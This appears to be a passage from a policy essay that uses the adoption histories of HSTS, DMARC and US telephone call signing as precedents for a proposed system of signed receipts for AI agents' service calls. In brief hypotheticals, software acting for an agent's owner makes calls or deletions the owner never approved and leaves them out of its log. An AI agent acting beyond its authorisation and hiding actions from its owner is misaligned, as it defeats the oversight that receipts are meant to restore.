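A website turns on HSTS by sending a header, a line of settings that accompanies a page. It can have three fields.

| Field | Effect |
|---|---|
| max-age | Sets how many seconds the browser remembers the rule. A year is 31,536,000, and 0 cancels the rule. |
| includeSubDomains | Extends the rule to every subdomain, such as mail.example.com |
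| preload | Shows that the owner wants the site on the list built into browsers |

While the rule is in force, the browser changes any HTTP request for the site to HTTPS before sending it. If the site's certificate has a problem, the browser blocks the page and doesn't let the user click past the error.

The browser receives the rule only after it has reached the site over HTTPS. A traveller who visits the airline's site for the first time on the hotel's Wi-Fi is therefore unprotected. The traveller is also unprotected after the rule expires or after clearing the browser's history.

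The preload list closes this gap. Google maintains a list of domains that Chrome contacts only over HTTPS from the first visit, and other browser makers base their lists on it. To join, a site needs a valid certificate, a redirect from HTTP to HTTPS, and a header with all three fields and a max-age of at least a year. The owner then submits the domain through a web form. The list has an expiry date, so people who stop updating their browsers eventually lose its protection.

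### Browsers pressed for HTTPS instead

Browser makers never made HSTS compulsory, although they eventually required Certificate Transparency. They pressured websites to adopt HTTPS, which a site can use without HSTS.

| Date | What happened to sites without HTTPS |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search engine began to rank them slightly lower |
| January 2017 | Chrome labelled their pages "Not secure" if the pages collected passwords or card numbers |
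| October 2017 | Chrome extended the label to pages where someone entered data, and to all HTTP pages in Incognito mode |
| 2018 | Mozilla announced that new Firefox features would not work on them |
| July 2018 | Chrome labelled all their pages |
| 2026 | Chrome began asking users for permission before connecting to them |

Google announced the search change in *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014). In *Moving towards a more secure web*, Schechter (2016) gave website owners four months' notice of the first label and told them that Google planned to label every HTTP page eventually. In *A secure web is here to stay*, Schechter (2018) set the date for labelling every HTTP page. By then, more than ten Chrome features worked only over HTTPS, according to DigiCert.

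Meanwhile, the cost of compliance fell. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates in 2015, and by 2024 it had issued over 56% of the certificates in use, according to HTTP Archive. Its software also renews certificates automatically, which saves staff time.

HTTPS grew quickly under this combination. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the HTTPS share of page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. It is hard to say how much of this growth the labels caused. Months before Chrome labelled every HTTP page, the share was already 68% on Android and Windows and over 78% on Macs, according to VentureBeat's *Chrome will start marking all HTTP sites as not secure in July*. Much of the growth therefore came before the strongest label, though website owners had known since 2016 that it was coming.

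Google has never set a hard deadline for HSTS, though it still sets them for other security changes. From 15 March 2027, for example, Chrome will show a full-page warning for certificates that depend on one older type of key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). The US government required HSTS only on its own websites, through a 2015 White House policy and a 2017 order to federal agencies.

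### How many sites chose HSTS

In November 2014, two years after the standard came out, Kranch and Bonneau checked the million most visited websites. Only 12,593 of 1,146,249 responses, or 1.1%, included an attempt at HSTS. Another 66,498 sites, including Chase, Citibank, Gmail and HealthCare.gov, redirected visitors to HTTPS without using HSTS. Their operators evidently wanted encrypted connections but left visitors open to stripping.

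Of the sites that tried HSTS, 59.5% made a mistake that undermined it. The most common problems were:

- 5,554 sites did not redirect visitors from HTTP to HTTPS, so some browsers would never have received the rule.
- 2,213 set a max-age of a day or less, and 15 of them chose one second.
- 774 sent the header and then redirected the visitor back to HTTP.
- 517 sent the header only over HTTP, where browsers ignore it.

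Even PayPal, which employed the standard's lead author, sent a malformed header. Nearly half of the sites that avoided these errors could still leak data, because they let browsers send cookies (the small files that often keep a user logged in) to subdomains that HSTS didn't cover.

The best long-term figures come from the security researcher Scott Helme, who has repeatedly crawled a list of the top million sites. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026 Ten Years of Web Security* (Helme, 2026) gives these totals. The last column is the number of HSTS sites divided by the number that redirect to HTTPS.

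| Crawl | Redirect to HTTPS | Send HSTS | HSTS relative to redirects |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 62,043 | 11,308 | 18% |
| March 2020 | 528,498 | 132,466 | 25% |
| June 2022 | 589,979 | 188,492 | 32% |
| June 2026 | 658,038 | 252,846 | 38% |

In the latest crawl, about 80% of the 819,002 sites that responded redirected to HTTPS, and 31% sent the HSTS header. At least 405,000 sites had moved to HTTPS, which is harder than adding the header, but had not added it.

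W3Techs' *Usage of HTTP Strict Transport Security as site element* (2026) gives a higher figure of 43.4% for the top million sites, and 60.4% for the top thousand. Both surveys show that a large share of sites still don't use HSTS. If receipts followed the same pattern, a traveller would be more likely to get one from a major airline than from a small hotel.

Many sites also use weak HSTS settings. Helme found that only half of the HSTS sites covered their subdomains and 69% set a max-age of at least a year. Only 53,019 sites, about 6% of those that responded, had all the settings that the preload list requires. A count of services that sign receipts could be misleading in the same way, since x402's receipts don't include a hash of what the agent bought.

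### Who joined the preload list

Roig and Gatdula (2019), in *HSTS Preloading is Ineffective as a Long-Term, Wide-Scale MITM-Prevention Solution*, traced the list's growth from 411 entries in March 2013 to 41,308 in December 2017. They then visited a random sample of 2,006 entries. About 20% didn't work and another 10% were test sites with no real content. Personal sites and blogs made up 22%, while banks made up 0.25%. They also looked for the websites of 250 leading Asian banks and found two on the list.

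Owners who joined often failed to keep meeting the requirements. In March 2023, *HSTS preload list pruning* (DeBlasio, 2023) warned that Google would remove sites that failed the rules at least twice, at least two weeks apart, when tested from two parts of the internet. The removals the following month cut the list by almost half, according to *FYI* (DeBlasio, 2023). Google had published the requirements years earlier but never enforced them. An agent platform that gave services a "signs receipts" label would need to keep testing them, or many of the labels would soon be wrong.

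The list now has around 165,000 working entries, according to *Securing the Web with HSTS-Enforced* (van Diepen, Zapletal and Kuipers, 2026). The paper's manual check found that most major international banks were still missing.

### The risk of locking out visitors

Roig and Gatdula point out that joining the preload list is free and takes a couple of minutes. They blame the low numbers on the need to opt in, since most people stick with the default. That is probably part of the explanation, but the owner also has to be sure that every subdomain works over HTTPS, including any that outside suppliers run, which is harder than filling in the form.

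text/plain's *HSTS Preload and Subdomains* (2018) describes how this can go wrong with marketing emails. A company's emails may contain links to a subdomain run by its mailing supplier. If the supplier doesn't support HTTPS, preloading the company's domain breaks every link, and the company may have to change suppliers to fix them.

Consider a hypothetical shop that earns $2,000 a day from such links. If it preloads its domain and then asks to leave the list, the removal takes 6 to 12 weeks to reach most Chrome users, and the shop could lose $84,000 to $168,000 while it waits. If it had first tried the header with a max-age of five minutes, the links would have worked again within five minutes after it cancelled the rule, and it would have lost about $7 more.

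Large organisations have made this mistake too. Twitter had to withdraw from preloading because of one subdomain, and the US Government Publishing Office found forgotten subdomains only when preloading broke them. Chromium's *HSTS preload list removals for Chrome 55* quotes a site owner who had "jumped the gun" and could no longer read news feeds from sites without HTTPS. Facebook was more careful, starting in 2012 with a max-age of 60 seconds for users who had chosen secure browsing and extending HSTS to everyone in 2014.

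Receipts carry little of this risk. If an airline submits them in the background, a fault in its signing system doesn't have to stop anyone from buying a ticket. But the rest of the comparison favours HSTS.

| | HSTS | Signed receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits most | The site and its own visitors | The agent's owner and outsiders |
| Running cost | Close to nothing once HTTPS works | Keys, a log and staff |
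| Main risk to the company | Locking out visitors | Giving customers evidence for claims |
| How it can limit the risk | Start with a short max-age | Make fewer mistakes, or don't sign |

A bank that turns on HSTS protects its customers' accounts even if no other bank does the same, and it creates no evidence against itself. Voluntary adoption of receipts would therefore probably be well below 31%, even if every agent platform supported them. The comparison isn't exact. Kranch and Bonneau suspected that many developers hadn't heard of HSTS, whereas a platform could easily tell the services in its directory about receipts.

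### When an intermediary chooses the default

Helme found that another header, Report-To, spread much faster. It lets a website collect reports of failed connections and other problems from its visitors' browsers. About 12,000 sites used it in 2020 and 289,021 in June 2026, more than used HSTS. About 97% of them sent reports to Cloudflare, which turns on this kind of reporting by default for the sites it serves.

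Cloudflare also offers HSTS, but in 2016 its representative described it as a setting that customers had to turn on themselves, after a strong warning. That caution was probably right, because turning on HSTS for everyone would have locked visitors out of some sites. Error reports can't lock visitors out, and receipts wouldn't either, so a content delivery network could sign receipts by default without breaking its customers' websites. Customers who feared legal claims could still turn signing off, but they would have to know about it and make the effort.

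### Chrome's new warning

Google has now strengthened Chrome's HTTPS default. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, October 2026) announced that the browser asks all users for permission before it makes an insecure connection to a public website. It explains that the "Not secure" label came too late to protect people, because it appeared only after the browser had connected. The label also never appeared for brief HTTP connections that redirected to HTTPS, which stripping attacks exploit.

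Chrome asks again about a site only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks. It also exempts local addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, because their owners can't get ordinary certificates. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no warnings in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more, according to early Google figures quoted in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026).

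Warnings are this rare because Google waited until nearly all sites had HTTPS. It had offered the same protection as an optional setting since 2022, tested the default on a small share of users, and contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP visits before the change. This fits the earlier model, in which refusal benefited a platform only when signing exceeded about 91%. Google waited for a higher share than that, even though it was only warning users and not refusing sites.

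The change makes HSTS less necessary. If an attacker on the hotel's Wi-Fi blocks the encrypted connection, Chrome now warns the traveller instead of falling back to HTTP. This works on a first visit, and the airline doesn't have to do anything. Preloading adds so little to this that the list's maintainers no longer recommend it, although they still recommend the HSTS header.

The header is still useful because people can click past Chrome's warning, as they often do with certificate warnings, while HSTS removes that choice. Google says Chrome is also the first browser to turn on this protection for everyone by default, so users of other browsers may still depend on HSTS.

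van Diepen and colleagues propose going further by treating every website as if it had HSTS unless its owner publishes an exemption that an attacker cannot forge. They built this into a modified version of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and it blocked the stripping attacks in their tests. The slowest check for an exemption took 134 milliseconds. Participants at the 2016 meeting had already wanted to turn the preload list into a list of exceptions, but too many sites then lacked HTTPS.

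Such a default would be particularly useful for agents. Van Diepen and colleagues note that common programming tools, such as Python's requests library, follow an "http://" address as written instead of trying HTTPS first. An agent that calls a service through one of these tools gets no warning from Chrome, and there may be nobody watching to respond to one.

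## DMARC: what mailbox providers required, and what they report

The largest mailbox providers now require companies that send a lot of email to use DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance), whereas browser makers never required HSTS. DMARC lets the owner of a domain, such as an airline, tell mailbox providers what to do with messages that falsely claim to come from it. Gmail and Yahoo introduced the requirement in 2024, and most of the senders that then adopted DMARC chose the weakest setting, which blocks nothing. If an agent platform required receipts, services might likewise sign the least informative receipt it would accept.

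DMARC also includes a reporting system, which is the closest thing to a service's receipt already in wide use. Mailbox providers voluntarily send domain owners daily reports on the mail they received that claimed to come from those owners' domains.

### One forged message

Suppose a thief sends the traveller's Gmail account a message with bookings@airline.example in the "From" line, asking for $35 to confirm a bag on the Oslo flight. Email's basic rules let a sender put any address there, so Gmail needs other ways to check who sent a message.

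With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Gmail looks up the list for the domain in the message's return address, which readers rarely see. The thief can put thief.example in that address and publish a list that includes the thief's own server.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender adds a digital signature, and Gmail checks it with a public key that the signing domain has published. The thief can sign as thief.example, and the signature will be valid.

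DMARC adds a test called alignment, which requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line.

| Check | What Gmail finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The server is on the list for thief.example | Pass |
| DKIM | The signature from thief.example is valid | Pass |
| Alignment | The "From" line names airline.example | Fail |
| DMARC | Neither pass belongs to the airline | Fail |

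A genuine message needs only one aligned pass. Under the default setting, a pass for news.airline.example also counts for airline.example.

What happens to the forged message depends partly on the policy the airline has published:

- **none** expresses no preference, so Gmail's ordinary spam filters decide.
- **quarantine** asks Gmail to treat the message as suspicious, which usually means the spam folder.
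- **reject** tells Gmail that the airline considers the message an invalid use of its name.

DMARC stops only forgeries of the exact domain. The thief could register airline-bags.example, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC perfectly, and pass every check.

### Policies that broke mailing lists

In January 2012 a group that included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, PayPal, Facebook and Bank of America launched DMARC. DMARC needed domain owners to publish policies and mailbox providers to act on them. The group already had both, since some of these companies ran mailboxes and others had names that thieves often forged. No comparable group has launched receipts.

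A policy of "reject" suits a bank that sends mail straight to its customers but works badly for a domain whose users write to mailing lists, as Yahoo's users did. In April 2014 Yahoo set yahoo.com to "reject" because spammers were sending mail in its users' names, and AOL soon did the same with its domain.

A mailing list resends each message to all its subscribers from its own server, which isn't on Yahoo's SPF list. Many lists also add a footer, which breaks the DKIM signature. When a Yahoo user posted to a list, other subscribers' mailbox providers, such as Gmail, received a message from yahoo.com that failed DMARC, and rejected it. The list's software could then treat those subscribers' addresses as invalid and unsubscribe them.

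Mailing list operators had to fix a problem that Yahoo had caused. Their software now replaces the address in the "From" line with one at the list's own domain, so bob@example.com might become bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) calls such workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established. Developers have spent a decade on alternatives, but none is widely used.

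The current version of the standard, edited by Herr and Levine, replaced the 2015 version in May 2026. It says that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish "reject". A domain that still wants to publish "reject" should first spend at least a month at "none" and then at least another at "quarantine". Mailbox providers must not reject a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject", and if they have no other information, they must treat the policy as "quarantine". The editors write that few providers make allowances for forwarded mail and that advice in a standard is unlikely to change that.

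Intermediaries could cause similar trouble for receipts. If a travel company rewrites an agent's request before passing it to the airline, the hash in the airline's receipt won't match the request the agent sent. A platform that refused every booking with a mismatch would block honest ones. The platform would need a receipt from the travel company for the agent's request and another from the airline for the rewritten version.

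### A government order that required "reject"

Few domains used DMARC while it was voluntary. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) checked a list of the million most popular websites in 2017, and *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) scanned domain names more generally. The last three columns of this table give shares of only those domains that had a DMARC record.

| Scan | Domains with DMARC | none | quarantine | reject |
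|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top million websites, 2017 | 4.6% | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| Domain names generally, 2022 | 3% | 50% | 11% | 37% |

The two scans covered different kinds of domain, so the table doesn't show a trend. In both scans, at most about 1% of all domains had a policy of "reject".

In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to set their DMARC policies to "reject" within a year. The same order, Binding Operational Directive 18-01, required them to use HSTS. *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) puts adherence among those agencies at over 99% and compares this with Chile, which has no such order for the 915 organisations it has designated as vital. Of those organisations, 766 (84%) had faulty email authentication.

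The comparison with Chile is loose, because the countries differ in other ways and Mellafe's count of faults covers more than DMARC. But the American result is strong evidence that a mandate can lead to real use when it specifies the strong setting. Federal agencies had no customers to lose by complying and could not move to another jurisdiction to avoid the order. Compliance was also easy to check, since anyone can look up a domain's DMARC policy in seconds. Checking receipts would be harder because Sello encrypts them to the owner, so an inspector would have to place test orders or ask owners for copies.

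### What Gmail and Yahoo required

Google and Yahoo announced their rules together in October 2023, so neither had to worry that senders would favour the other. Few companies could manage if they couldn't reach either provider's users.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Gmail began to require some form of authentication for all mail |
| February 2024 | Gmail began returning temporary errors for a small share of bulk senders' failing mail |
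| April 2024 | Gmail began rejecting some failing mail, and gradually rejected more |
| June 2024 | Gmail began enforcing the rule that bulk senders have a DMARC record |
| May 2025 | Microsoft began rejecting failing mail from large senders to its consumer addresses |
| November 2025 | Gmail stepped up both temporary and permanent rejections |

Most of these dates come from *Understanding Gmail and Yahoo DMARC Requirements* by dmarcian, which sells DMARC monitoring and so gains from stricter rules. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* confirms the last step.

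A temporary error normally makes the sending server try again later, so the first penalty delayed mail without losing it. Senders could also learn from the error codes what to fix. HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* quotes Google's advice to make changes during this period, before rejections began. An agent platform could similarly complete a booking while sending the airline an error that identifies the missing receipt.

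The rules were lighter for small senders. Google classes anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts in 24 hours as a bulk sender. Smaller senders need SPF or DKIM, but not a DMARC record. Google adds together all messages from the same primary domain to stop companies from staying under the limit by splitting up their mail. Yahoo also counts forged messages, so a small company could come under the stricter rules because someone else was forging its name.

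A limit like this would spare the small hotel site in the earlier example, which could not afford to sign, but it would also leave the site's customers without receipts.

Bulk senders had to publish a DMARC policy, but a policy of "none" was enough. Their messages also had to pass DMARC, with SPF or DKIM aligned to the "From" line. Many companies send newsletters through suppliers such as Mailchimp, and dmarcian says these suppliers had a new reason to set up authentication properly for their customers. As with Cloudflare and Certificate Transparency, an intermediary could do part of the work for many companies at once.

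### Less unauthenticated mail, but weak policies

Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after the 2022 requirement, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. The later rules cut unauthenticated messages by another 65%, or 265 billion fewer messages in 2024, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same messages, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still got through.

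Google was measuring the results of its own policy, and the fall may have more than one cause. Some honest senders fixed their settings, and some spammers probably gave up or learned to authenticate. The change was still quick. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

A year after the announcement, dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* reported that the "vast majority" of the domains that joined in the surge were still at "none", the minimum the rules required. dmarcian expected them to stay there until Google or Yahoo required more. It bases this on the domains it sees and would profit if they adopted stricter policies, but a company that has met a requirement has little reason to take on further risk.

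A stricter policy could block the company's own mail. An airline's domain may appear on booking confirmations, newsletters, invoices and staff email, each sent by a different system. If mail from one of these systems lacks an aligned signature, "reject" could stop genuine messages. Mail administrators gave this reason in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017). One said companies might "fear that they've forgotten something", and another thought big businesses wanted to test DMARC first. Herr and Levine say an owner may need many months of reports to be sure that all its mail will pass.

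The mailbox providers needed strict policies less than the owners of forged names did. They mainly wanted to know who was responsible for the bulk mail arriving on their servers, and they could learn that from aligned messages. A policy of "none" does little for the traveller who received the forged message about the bag, because the airline has not asked Gmail to block it. The mandate therefore led senders to align their messages, which helped the providers, but often to publish only the minimum policy, which gave other people little protection.

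A platform's rule on receipts could have the same weakness. If it required only "a signed receipt", services could comply with a receipt like x402's, which contains no hash of what the agent bought. The platform might be satisfied because it could still see which services had signed, but the owner could not use the receipt to settle a dispute over the fare. The rule would have to specify what the receipt must contain, just as the US directive specified "reject".

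### What a daily report contains

An airline that publishes a DMARC policy can include an address for reports. When Gmail receives mail in the airline's name, it already looks up the policy, so it finds the address at the same time. Once a day, it sends a file that summarises that mail. Brotman (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Aggregate Reporting*, sets out the format. For each server that sent mail in the airline's name, the report gives:

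- the server's internet address and the number of messages;
- the domain in the "From" line;
- the results of SPF and DKIM, and whether they were aligned;
- what the mailbox provider did under DMARC, with a reason if it departed from the airline's policy.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Gmail's report to the airline has three rows.

| Sending server | Messages | Aligned SPF | Aligned DKIM |
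|---|---|---|---|
| The airline's own | 41,200 | Pass | Pass |
| Its newsletter supplier's | 3,100 | Fail | Fail |
| Unknown | 870 | Fail | Fail |

The report identifies servers only by their addresses, so the airline has to work out that the second one belongs to its supplier. If the airline had gone straight to "reject", it would have put 7% of its genuine messages at risk. It can now ask the supplier to sign with the airline's domain, wait until later reports show that those messages pass, and then tighten its policy.

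The record of the unknown server's 870 messages is the part most like a receipt. The airline didn't send those messages and has no log of them. It knows about them only because a company that received them reported them without going through the sender. An agent's owner is in the same position when the operator's software makes a call the owner never approved and leaves it out of the log.

### Who asks for reports and who sends them

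Ashiq, Li and colleagues published the fullest study of the reports, *You've Got Report*, in 2023. They collected DMARC records for a year from domains ending in .com, .net, .org and .se, and found about 5.9 million in January 2023. Domain owners requested reports in 49% of these records. About 70% of those records directed the reports to another company, and seven companies' domains were the destination for 43% of the reports.

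Domain owners use these companies because the raw reports are hard to read. Google's *About DMARC reports* says a domain may receive up to hundreds of reports a day, and recommends a specialist service. Travellers with receipts from forty services would probably need a similar service, and would have to trust it with a record of everything their agents had done.

Popular domains were more likely to have DMARC records, and those with records were more likely to ask for reports. Among the 10,000 most popular domains on a list of a million, 45% had DMARC records, and 87% of those asked for reports. Among the 10,000 least popular, the figures were 14% and 63%.

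To study the senders of reports, the researchers bought accounts with seven large email services and sent test messages to them. All seven (Google Workspace, Gmail, Yahoo, Amazon, Fastmail and the Chinese services QQ and 163) sent back aggregate reports. The researchers had picked them from a list of companies known to send reports, so this doesn't show how common reporting is. They also surveyed mail administrators, and 26 of 63 (41%) said their systems sent reports. Small systems were about as likely to send them as large ones. But the researchers had recruited the administrators through mailing lists for email specialists, who probably care more about DMARC than most administrators do.

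### Why mailbox providers bear the cost

The standard recommends sending reports at least once a day but doesn't require it. Mailbox providers have several reasons to do it anyway.

The most direct reason for mailbox providers to send reports is that doing so improves the mail they receive. Brotman, who works at the internet provider Comcast, explains that domain owners are more willing to use "quarantine" and "reject" when they can see the effects, and that mailbox providers can then act on those policies with more confidence. When Gmail can safely reject a forged message, its spam filters don't have to check it and its users don't have to see it. Sending reports takes resources, but Gmail gets part of the benefit.

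Large mailbox providers also send mail, so they benefit from each other's reports. Google, for example, needs to know who is forging gmail.com, and it can learn this from reports sent by Yahoo and others. This gives the industry a shared interest in continuing to report, but the incentive for any one company is weak, because a company that stopped sending reports would not automatically stop receiving them.

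Reports also take little extra work and data, because the mailbox provider has already checked SPF and DKIM and sends totals instead of a record for each message. The reports in the study's tests were 3.6 to 4.8 KB each, although reports on busy domains would be larger. If the large service in the earlier example sent a 5 KB summary each day to each of 100,000 owners, it would send 500 MB a day, compared with 40 GB for a receipt of every call.

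Finally, the reports carry little legal risk because they are mostly about other people's conduct. Gmail's report on the 870 forged messages is evidence against the forger, whereas a receipt for the Oslo ticket could be evidence against the airline that signed it. I think this low risk is the most important reason that reporting spread without a mandate, and receipts don't share it. Mailbox providers' willingness to report is therefore good evidence that services would tell owners about suspicious agents, but poor evidence that they would document their own sales.

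Some mailbox providers still decline to send reports. Herr and Levine say the usual reasons are limited resources, a policy against sharing data, and concern for users' privacy.

### Why reports on single messages are rare

DMARC also has a second kind of report, which describes a single message that failed. These reports would often be more useful because they can show what a forger wrote. None of the seven email services that Ashiq and colleagues tested sent them, although OpenDMARC, one of the two free programs they tested, could. Herr and Levine say that most mailbox providers refuse to send these reports for privacy reasons, and that those that send them often remove so much that the reports lose much of their value.

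Legitimate messages can also fail DMARC. Suppose an airline employee posts from a work address to a mailing list for people with a serious illness. The list changes the message, which then fails DMARC at Gmail, and a report goes to the employer, which owns the domain. An aggregate report would only add one to a count, revealing almost nothing.

Privacy is less of an obstacle to sending receipts to a traveller, because the traveller owns the agent and the booking. It is a bigger obstacle when the agent's owner is an employer and the call concerns a job applicant. The employer already receives the background check, but a receipt that repeated its contents would be another copy to protect. Using hashes instead, as Sello does, avoids most of this problem.

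Reporting each message separately also lets attackers control the number of reports. An attacker who sends a million forged messages could trigger a million reports, whereas an aggregate report would need only a larger number in one column.

Even aggregate reports can be misused. An attacker can publish a DMARC record that lists someone else's address and send a short message to a mailbox provider, which then sends its report to the victim. In the study, Yahoo accepted at least 50 addresses in one record and didn't check whether their owner had agreed. An exchange of about 200 bytes could therefore produce 50 reports of 4,626 bytes each, or more than 1,100 times as much data. Google Workspace, Gmail and QQ also skipped the check. When the researchers told all the companies about the problem, only Google and Yahoo replied, and Yahoo dismissed it as non-critical.

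The 2015 standard only recommended this check, and the 2026 version requires it. A receipt system needs the same protection. In Sello, the agent's token can specify the log to which the service sends receipts. Unless the service limits which logs it will use, a malicious token could direct a busy service's receipts to a victim's server.

### How the reports differ from receipts

| | DMARC aggregate report | Sello receipt |
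|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The mailbox provider that received the mail | The service that received the call |
| Who gets it | The domain's owner or a company it chooses | The agent's owner |
| What it covers | Usually a day's mail, in totals | One call |
| Where it goes | By private email | To a public log, in encrypted form |
| Signature | None on the report itself | The service's |

The report itself is unsigned, and Brotman warns that its data may be forged, but the standard requires the email that carries it to pass DMARC. If that email has a DKIM signature, an airline that keeps the whole message has fairly good evidence that the report came from Gmail. The email can also pass with SPF alone, which leaves nothing for an outsider to check later. Most domain owners don't keep the reports as evidence. They load the numbers into a database, and Brotman notes that the files usually have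 little value after that.

The reports are also incomplete. They come only from mailbox providers that choose to send them, and when a provider sends none, the domain owner can't tell whether it received no mail or doesn't report. Some providers reject a message as soon as it fails SPF, before seeing the "From" line, and these messages never appear in a report.

Services could still borrow the idea and send owners daily summaries of calls. The token an agent presents could include the owner's address for reports, as a DMARC record does. In the earlier example of the architecture firm, the storage company's summary would show one deletion that day, while the operator's log showed none. The firm would know to investigate, and the storage company would not have had to sign anything or describe the deleted files.

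A company that objects to receipts because of legal claims might accept this, since a count reveals little about how it handled any one request. For the same reason, a summary would not help with the Oslo ticket. The traveller would learn that the agent had made one booking, but not whether the airline had received a request for a refundable fare.

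## US telephone calls: what happened when the law required signing

US carriers (telephone companies) sign calls because the law requires it, whereas DMARC began as an agreement among companies. The requirement took effect in 2021 and is the closest precedent for a law on receipts. Under it, the largest carriers now sign about 85% of the calls they exchange. But a carrier must also state how well it knows the caller, who is usually a paying customer, and many carriers overstate this.

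### What the carrier signs

Suppose the thief who forged the airline's email now phones the traveller about the $35 bag and makes the airline's number appear on the traveller's screen. This is called spoofing. US carriers try to prevent it with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for phone networks that use internet technology.

1. The thief's carrier writes a short record containing the number on display and a level of A, B or C, then signs the record with its secret key.
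2. The record travels with the call in a header, which also gives the location of the carrier's public key.
3. The traveller's carrier checks the signature. It can use the level to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

The level is called an attestation. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), summarises the industry's definitions.

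| Level | What the carrier claims | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer, and has confirmed the customer's link to the number | A customer calls from a number the carrier assigned |
| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but hasn't confirmed the link to the number | A business uses a number it got from another company |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller | A call arrives from abroad |

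The thief has no right to the airline's number, so an honest carrier would give the call a B at most. If the carrier gives it an A anyway, the signature will still be valid.

An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the rules on who may sign. A carrier needs a token issued under those rules to get a certificate from one of 11 approved companies. A carrier can hire another company to do the signing, but it must choose the level itself and use its own certificate, so the signature still names the carrier responsible.

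### Deadlines, exemptions and who paid

Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019, and the FCC phased in the duty to sign.

| Deadline | Who had to start signing |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2021 | Large carriers |
| 30 June 2022 | Small carriers that the FCC classed as having no facilities of their own |
| 30 June 2023 | Other small carriers |

The FCC originally gave all small carriers (those with 100,000 lines or fewer) until 2023, but set an earlier deadline for the second group after finding that they were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls (automated calls). A law on receipts could likewise give small companies more time unless they handle risky actions.

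The Act still exempts older networks that can't carry the signature, and resellers that control no network equipment don't have to sign either. Small satellite carriers have an extension, which nine companies claim. Carriers that can't get a token also have an extension, but the FCC's staff found that few of the claims for it were valid. Of 338 filings, 272 gave a reason that belonged to a different exemption, and another 57 didn't justify the claim. The FCC now proposes to abolish the token extension.

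Carriers pay for their own signing systems, and their fees also fund the governance authority. The Act bars them from charging consumers and small businesses separately for signing, but they can recover the cost through their ordinary prices. Congress therefore settled who pays, the question that has held back receipts. The company that signs has to pay, even though much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

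### How many calls arrive signed

The best-known figures come from TNS, which sells call-analysis services to carriers. In 2025, 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers (including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Comcast) was signed, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026). In mid-2026, three years after the last of the deadlines, TNS (2026) put the figures at about 85% and 20%.

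TNS draws on more than 1.9 billion call events a day from over 150 carriers, but these percentages cover only calls that pass from one carrier to another. TNS also sells a service that helps small carriers replace old equipment, so it gains from drawing attention to the gap.

TransNexus, which sells signing software, measures the share of calls that are still signed when they reach its customers. The company told the FCC that this share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. It then recovered to a record 54.3%, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). The data come from hundreds of carriers, but these carriers are all TransNexus customers and may not be typical.

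Even with these limits, the figures show that the law led to far wider adoption among large carriers than HSTS has reached voluntarily among leading websites, about 31% of which use it. But five years after the first deadline, nearly half the calls in TransNexus's sample still arrived unsigned.

### Older networks that drop the signature

Many calls that arrive unsigned were signed when they began. Suppose the real airline phones the traveller, and its carrier signs the call with an A. To save money, the carrier hands the call to a long-distance company whose older switching equipment can't carry the header, so the signature is lost. The traveller's carrier receives an unsigned call from the airline's number, which looks much like the thief's. A carrier further along can sign the call again, but only with a C, because it doesn't know who made the call.

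The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* describes older networks as a leading cause of unsigned calls. Small carriers have more old network equipment, and TNS attributes their low signing figures largely to the cost of replacing it. The Act's exemption also lets a carrier avoid the duty to sign by keeping its old equipment.

Some companies may be doing this deliberately. ACA International, a trade association, and other groups told the FCC that scammers route calls through older networks to remove the signature and make the calls less likely to be blocked. TransNexus warned that a carrier could sign all its calls, send them by a route that strips the signatures, and still claim to comply. In 2025 the FCC proposed giving carriers two years to upgrade these networks or adopt another way of authenticating calls, but it has not yet made a final decision.

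Receipts could be lost in a similar way. Under Sello, the airline can issue a receipt to the traveller only if it gets the agent's token. A travel company that takes the booking and places its own order with the airline may never pass the token on. If a law covered only services that receive a token, intermediaries could easily keep airlines outside it by not passing on the token.

### How often an A is wrong

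The levels do contain some information. In July 2026, TransNexus found that calls with a C were about five times as likely to be robocalls as calls with an A.

| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.7% | 1.7% |
| B | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| C | 8.1% | 8.7% |

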